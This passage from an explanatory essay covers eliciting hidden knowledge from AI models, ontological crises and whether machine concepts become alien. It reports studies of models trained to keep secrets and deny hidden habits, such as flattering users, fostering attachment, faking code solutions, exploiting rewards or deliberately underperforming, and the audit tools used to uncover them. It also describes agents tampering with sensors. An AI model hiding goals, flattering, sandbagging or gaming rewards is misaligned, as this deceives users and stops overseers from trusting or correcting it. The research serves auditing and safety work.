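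*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, so that people can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This might help if the model learns that better evaluators are better because their judgments are closer to the truth. But the model will never have trained with an ideal evaluator, so it might instead give the answer that a very careful person would approve, and a good enough trick could still fool that person.

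### What people call a tree

Language models raise a version of the same problem, because they learn from text that people wrote. The forum post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees as an example. People have some way of deciding whether an object is a tree, and a convincing fake can fool them. Predicting what people write depends more on what they would *call* a tree than on whether the object really is one, because people who are fooled by a fake will write about it as if it were real.

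We can tell the model in plain English that we mean an actual tree, but it may still misinterpret "actual", because it learned that word too from people who could be fooled. Similarly, training on care-home records pushes a model more strongly to learn when nurses write "content" than to learn when residents are content.

In the comments, a reader objected that a model rewarded for cutting down real trees would have to learn what trees are. The author replied that if a person gives the reward, the model could replace the tree with papier-mâché and still be rewarded. This reply works when nobody ever finds out, but people often do, and then they write about it. For example, a resident who hides her misery may stop eating, or tell her daughter a year later. Predicting records of these events takes more than predicting the nurse's note.

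This is one reason to expect language models to represent the difference between how people seem and how they are. Claude's deflection vectors, which respond to emotions that a speaker is hiding, are some evidence that they do. But the researchers found those vectors using dialogues in which a reader could know what the character was hiding, so the vectors don't show what the model would represent if no reader could know.

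The post's author has some hope that "actually a tree" is a useful concept for many kinds of mind, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. A capable system might then have the concept for its own purposes, and using that concept might be easier for a reporter than simulating a person. The author expects this to become less likely as systems become more capable than people.

### Searching for truth without labels

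If human labels are the problem, researchers could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. They took yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then fitted a probe that turned the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" version being true and p⁻ for the "No" version, making this total as small as possible:

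[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The right-hand term is small when at least one is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the total is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

On average, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In one model, putting wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. This was a promising sign that a probe could find what a model represents as true when the model outputs something else, although these prompts didn't make most of the other models' answers less accurate.

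*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) then proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula equally well. Suppose each question is about a resident's message, and the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the message has an exclamation mark, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The total is zero, the best possible score, although the probe detects only exclamation marks.

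The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether the method finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many instead identified the added word perfectly.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes mostly learned to detect her opinion. In another experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general views, but almost half of the probes still learned to predict what she would say about texts on companies. Similarly, a probe meant to detect whether a resident is content could instead detect whether a nurse thinks so.

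Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. Burns and colleagues had already removed the most prominent one, the difference between texts ending in "Yes" and "No". But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature isn't necessarily knowledge either.

Researchers also started to build models whose hidden knowledge they knew. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer wrongly in marked contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when the models answered wrongly. A model's activations can therefore contain the right answer in a readable form while its output is wrong, at least when researchers have trained it to answer wrongly.

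### Recovering planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny having one. One model gave hints about a word without ever using it, another followed coded instructions in its prompt, and a third gave answers that assumed the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using different tools.

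One of the most effective methods was to start the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:". Another was to make the model write the user's side of the conversation, which perhaps worked because the model had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. On direct questions about the coded instruction and the user's gender, these methods led to the right guess more than 90% of the time. For gender, random guessing would be right half the time. Sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, the Jacobian lens without its matrix J, also helped with these two secrets, but less. Almost no method worked on direct questions about the secret word.

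The tools that read activations worked especially poorly on direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. This suggests researchers should look for a concept of happiness while a system is choosing a care plan rather than while it is refusing to discuss one.

The study also shows how planted secrets can mislead researchers. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), reported that both prompting and interpretability could reveal a secret word. In a draft of the later study, tools that read activations again did well on the word. But the researchers found that they had trained the models on so little other text that the activations were biased towards the secret, which made these tools unrealistically effective. For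 the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached, and had been further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its habit. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

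| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also, a helper that gives the model many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Also, a helper that makes the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also, a helper that starts the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also, summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Also, steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

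Tools that used the models' activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their habits from written descriptions and had weaker training to hide them. When the training to hide the habits was stronger, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

One of the model's habits was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. This resembles a system that reports happy residents only to inspectors. None of the tools that used activations helped to find the habit. But when the investigator made the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the habit in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker training.

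The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but didn't follow it up. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed items about the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

People may do better than this investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In another game that year, conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, so conversational tools may not uncover every kind of secret.

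### What a planted secret can test

These experiments show that people can sometimes recover information that a model's answers don't reveal. But the secrets were easy to put into words, such as "gold" or "the user is a woman", and someone had chosen them in advance. The guesser in Cywiński and colleagues' tests also knew what kind of secret to look for. A care-planning system might represent residents' moods in categories that have no name, so nobody could tell an investigator what to guess.

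All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden habit, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would report one in a model that had none. This matters because steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions. The habits may also have been unusually easy to find, since training a model on one narrow subject tends to leave clear traces in its activations.

Researchers could run a test closer to the diamond problem by training a reporter only on cases that observers can label, then trying it on cases where the experimenters know the truth but the observers would be fooled. For happiness, they could write detailed simulations of care-home residents and decide how each one feels. They would train the reporter on simulated residents whose feelings show, then test it on 100 who all look content, 50 of whom are hiding fear. A human simulator would label all 100 content and be right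 about half of them, while a direct translator could be right about nearly all of them if the predictor represented the fear.

The researchers should also try several ways of hiding fear and keep the subtlest ones out of training. If the reporter stayed accurate on those, it would be less likely to be simulating a slightly more careful observer. But the researchers can only test the reporter on tricks that someone has thought of.

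## What happens when a system's concepts change or outgrow ours?

A reporter that passes every test today may fail later, because a system that keeps learning may replace the concepts that the reporter learned to read. If the system's goal refers to those concepts, the goal may also lose its definite meaning. De Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a space at a certain temperature. The agent knows only classical physics, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal refers to nothing in the new model.

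Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejected this because the agent might tamper with whatever produces the readings, as with the delusion box. He looked instead for a way to translate the goal.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five.

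To translate the goal, the agent needs a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new location, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old location. The value of a new location is then the average value of the old locations it might correspond to, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc chose φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, which goes from the old model to the new one. The two maps should let either model do the other's job. For example, the agent should be able to predict a move in the new model by translating its location into the old model, making the move there, and translating the result back. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

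Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables showing where action x leads in the old and new models. A₀ and A₁ show what the agent sees at each location. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero if they are identical.

De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck at several different answers, and this was the best from ten runs:

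| New location | Corresponding old location | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But the translation is imperfect in the middle. Although moving right from location 2 leads to location 3, a prediction made through the old model gives location 3 a 28% probability and location 4 a 72% probability.

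The method gives a less obvious answer for a different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor, those are two different places. The map gives the place second from the right a value of 1 and the place third from the left a value of about 0.5, so the agent would go to the place second from the right. That choice follows from which maps let the two models predict each other best, not from a decision by whoever set the goal.

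De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computation for large ontologies, and it doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see the right end both before and after its discovery, whereas no sensor shows directly that a care-home resident is content.

### Copied people and divided happiness

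The same step is harder for the concept of a human. Suppose a future care system has the goal of keeping humans content, and in its model each human has one body and one mind. Then it learns that a mind can be copied and run on a computer. De Blanc's criterion compares only what happens and what the agent observes, so it would tend to match a copy to "human" if the copy talked and reacted as the original person did. Some people would accept that, but others would say the copy isn't a human.

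The system also has to decide whether copies of a person count as separate humans. If they do, it could increase the number of content humans by copying one content woman a thousand times. If all the copies count as the same woman, it could delete all but one of them without affecting its goal. The old model doesn't determine which answer is right, because nobody could copy a mind when the designers set the goal.

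Happiness could split in two, like the third location in the corridor. Suppose the system learns that what it modeled as happiness is two brain processes, one for enjoying things and one for wanting them. They usually rise and fall together, so one variable was enough in the old model. Then a new drug separates them. A resident who takes it enjoys her tea but never asks to see her daughter. Her state partly matches the old "happy" and partly the old "unhappy", so a map like de Blanc's might give it a value of 0.5. That number would depend on how well the two models predict each other, and it wouldn't measure whether her life had got better or worse.

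Earlier cases don't settle the new one, just as they didn't settle Terri Schiavo's. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes a change in a system's ontology from ordinary learning. A robot that learns of a new resident adds one item to a category it already had, but if it stops believing in humans as a category, its ontology has changed, and any safety rule that mentions humans may then have strange effects. Designers could try to prevent the ontology from changing, but a system that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn much. Del Rivo doesn't know how serious the problem will be in practice.

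### Why a machine might use other categories

A change of ontology is more worrying if the new concepts are ones that people don't have. Del Rivo describes three pressures in that direction:

- **Reality may not determine our concepts.** There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and people's categories may reflect their own needs and brains.
- **Other concepts may be more useful.** A system that has to answer hard scientific questions may invent new mathematics to do so. New concepts can be expensive to develop and use, as when someone calculates a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics. But they can also make hard problems easy, and cost matters less to a more capable system.
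- **The truth may be alien.** If the world is very different from our picture of it, a system that models the world more accurately will move further from our concepts.

The first and last of these ideas are in tension. If many sets of categories are equally good, there is no single true set for every capable system to converge on. The two ideas could still apply to different subjects, and Del Rivo expects some kinds of concept to change much more than others.

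*Perceptual concepts* cover things people can perceive, such as tables, trees and people. Del Rivo thinks that once a system can reliably pick out dogs, it probably won't find a better way to do it than using the features people use. *Theoretical concepts* describe the basic structure of reality, and these are likely to become alien to us. For example, we still share the ancient Greeks' concept of a dog, but we have replaced most of their physics. *Specialised concepts* exist for a particular activity, such as "pawn" in chess. A capable system may invent many of these for activities people have never thought about.

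Del Rivo counts "people" among the perceptual concepts, so the concept of a human should be fairly stable, at least until minds are copied. Happiness is harder to classify because the concept of a laughing face is perceptual, but the concept of the hidden state that explains a person's laughter, sleep and appetite is more like a theoretical one. A system with better brain science might therefore still recognise cheerful people but replace the concept it uses to explain their behaviour.

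Del Rivo connects these pressures to a curve conjectured by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. On this curve, weak systems are hard to interpret because their concepts are confused. As systems improve, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, which makes them easier to interpret. Beyond human level, their concepts become alien and harder to interpret again. Del Rivo doubts that this last stage applies to perceptual concepts. If it applies to other concepts, people may need automated tools to interpret the strongest systems.

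Chess is a good place to look for such a curve, because programs passed human level long ago. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. They found that many of its representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers may stop representing a concept once the network has used it to help choose a move. The result also compares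 layers within one network, whereas Olah's curve compares weaker systems with stronger ones.

### How alien would the concepts be?

Yudkowsky expects a much more extreme outcome than Del Rivo does. He describes an AI system's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" in a passage that Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter most.

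Wentworth then works out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. Designers couldn't give a powerful system human values, or even make it follow instructions reliably, because what they meant couldn't be translated faithfully into its concepts. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would use its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something that fitted this concept but needed fewer resources. Interpretability research would find only rough correlations that failed in new situations. Wentworth thinks it would be reasonable in such a world to put the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

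He thinks Yudkowsky's view has about a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. He expects instead that most human concepts can be translated faithfully and fairly briefly into a strong system's ontology, which would make all these approaches possible again.

A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, makes the worry more specific in a reply. A system might well have a recognisable concept of an electron, because electrons don't depend on who is studying them. But the boundaries of some concepts depend on the mind that uses them. For example, something is "easy to understand" only for a particular kind of mind, and a machine that never experiences effort may have no such category. The commenter calls these concepts *reflective* and argues that human values are full of them. Another commenter gives happiness, sadness and pain as examples.

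Another participant objected that predictions about people also depend on what goes on inside them, so a system that has to predict people will find it efficient to represent what they value, even if its own mind works differently. This is a strong reply for happiness, because the delivery agent benefits from tracking the guard's mood whether or not it has moods itself. But the agent would need to represent his mood only as precisely as its predictions require, and, as the participant acknowledged, it might not share the guard's values.

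Measuring the similarity between trained networks can't settle the disagreement, since most of those networks learned from human writing or photographs. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games and plays better than any person. If it has concepts that people lack, researchers can test whether people can learn them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran this test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), having first described it in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for concepts without using human labels. AlphaZero searches many possible sequences of moves from a position and picks one. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen sequence scored higher at each step than worse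 sequences, favouring directions that used few of the activation's numbers. To find interesting positions, they selected ones where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves as best.

This produced many directions, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.
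2. **Is it new?** They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages. The second stage shows that a pattern is less prominent in human games, which is limited evidence of novelty because some player may still have thought of it.

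Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles without being told what the concepts were. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
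| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this varied, which would make the gain less than three times the error instead of seven.

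In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them in this way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

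This is the best evidence so far that people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts, but it is limited. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept because they had only four participants. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule out these explanations.

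The method could still be useful in a care home. Staff could study examples of residents whom a robot puts in the same category, then try to predict where it will put new residents. If the category was "no trouble", they would soon notice that it included both contented and sedated residents. They wouldn't need a name for the category, just as the grandmasters didn't need names for AlphaZero's ideas. But a chess player can test an unfamiliar idea by seeing whether it wins games. If the robot grouped residents in a surprising way, staff would have no final score to help them judge whether it had discovered something about happiness or made a mistake.

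### New words for machine concepts

People need a name for a machine's concept if they want to discuss it or use it in an instruction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar names are misleading. If researchers find a part of a network that tracks roughly what we call sentiment and name it "sentiment", they will tend to assume it matches the human concept. A new word, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, reminds them that they still have to find out how the two differ.

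Hewitt and colleagues don't expect larger models to remove the need for such words. They accept that machines' concepts may have seemed to get closer to ours while machines were catching up with human abilities, but they expect the gap to widen as machines become able to do things we can't. This is plausible for AlphaZero's plans but less obvious for a language model's concept of happiness, since human writing is still a large part of what the model learns from.

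They also tested a way to teach a language model a new word. A model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added an embedding for the new word and trained only that embedding. Each training example contained an instruction that used the word, an answer that fitted the intended meaning, and an answer that didn't.

In one experiment, the new word meant roughly "different from your last answer". The researchers had a Gemma model guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guesses, with each number equally likely, would give a 69% chance after ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

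Another word captured a concept of the model's own. Gemma scored its own answers to many questions, and the researchers trained the word on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe, but it refused to give a recipe when they asked for an answer that was extremely *not* "good". The refusal was consistent with Gemma's scoring, since it often gave refusals its lowest scores. But the average scores for the two kinds of answer were close, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

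In the follow-up paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer Gemma model to explain words it had learned in this way. They checked each explanation by replacing the word with it in the prompt and seeing whether the model behaved similarly. They tested seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its normal answers to the training examples. Gemma's longer explanations moved it 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms 39%.

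Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For a word that meant "one sentence long", Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The two models therefore shared a meaning of "lack" that people don't have, which is another reason not to treat agreement between models as evidence that they agree with us.

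An explanation can also pass this check without being accurate. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning answers with truncated sentences, missing words or random characters, although a wrong answer can be fluent and complete. Yet Gemma's longer explanation of the word made its answers score as more wrong than the training examples. If a model explained its concept of happiness in a way that reproduced its behaviour, people would still need to test the explanation on cases where the usual signs of happiness are misleading.

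Researchers have mostly used the method to teach models concepts that people already had, but they could adapt the experiment on "good" answers to study happiness. A language model could write many accounts of a day in a resident's life and score how happy she was in each. The researchers would train a new word, "happy-M", on the highest- and lowest-scoring days, then ask for a day that was extremely happy-M. If the model described a woman who napped, took her tablets and asked for nothing, the staff would know not to use its concept as a goal. If the day was strange but not clearly bad, they would have to decide whether the model's concept captured something about happiness that they had missed.
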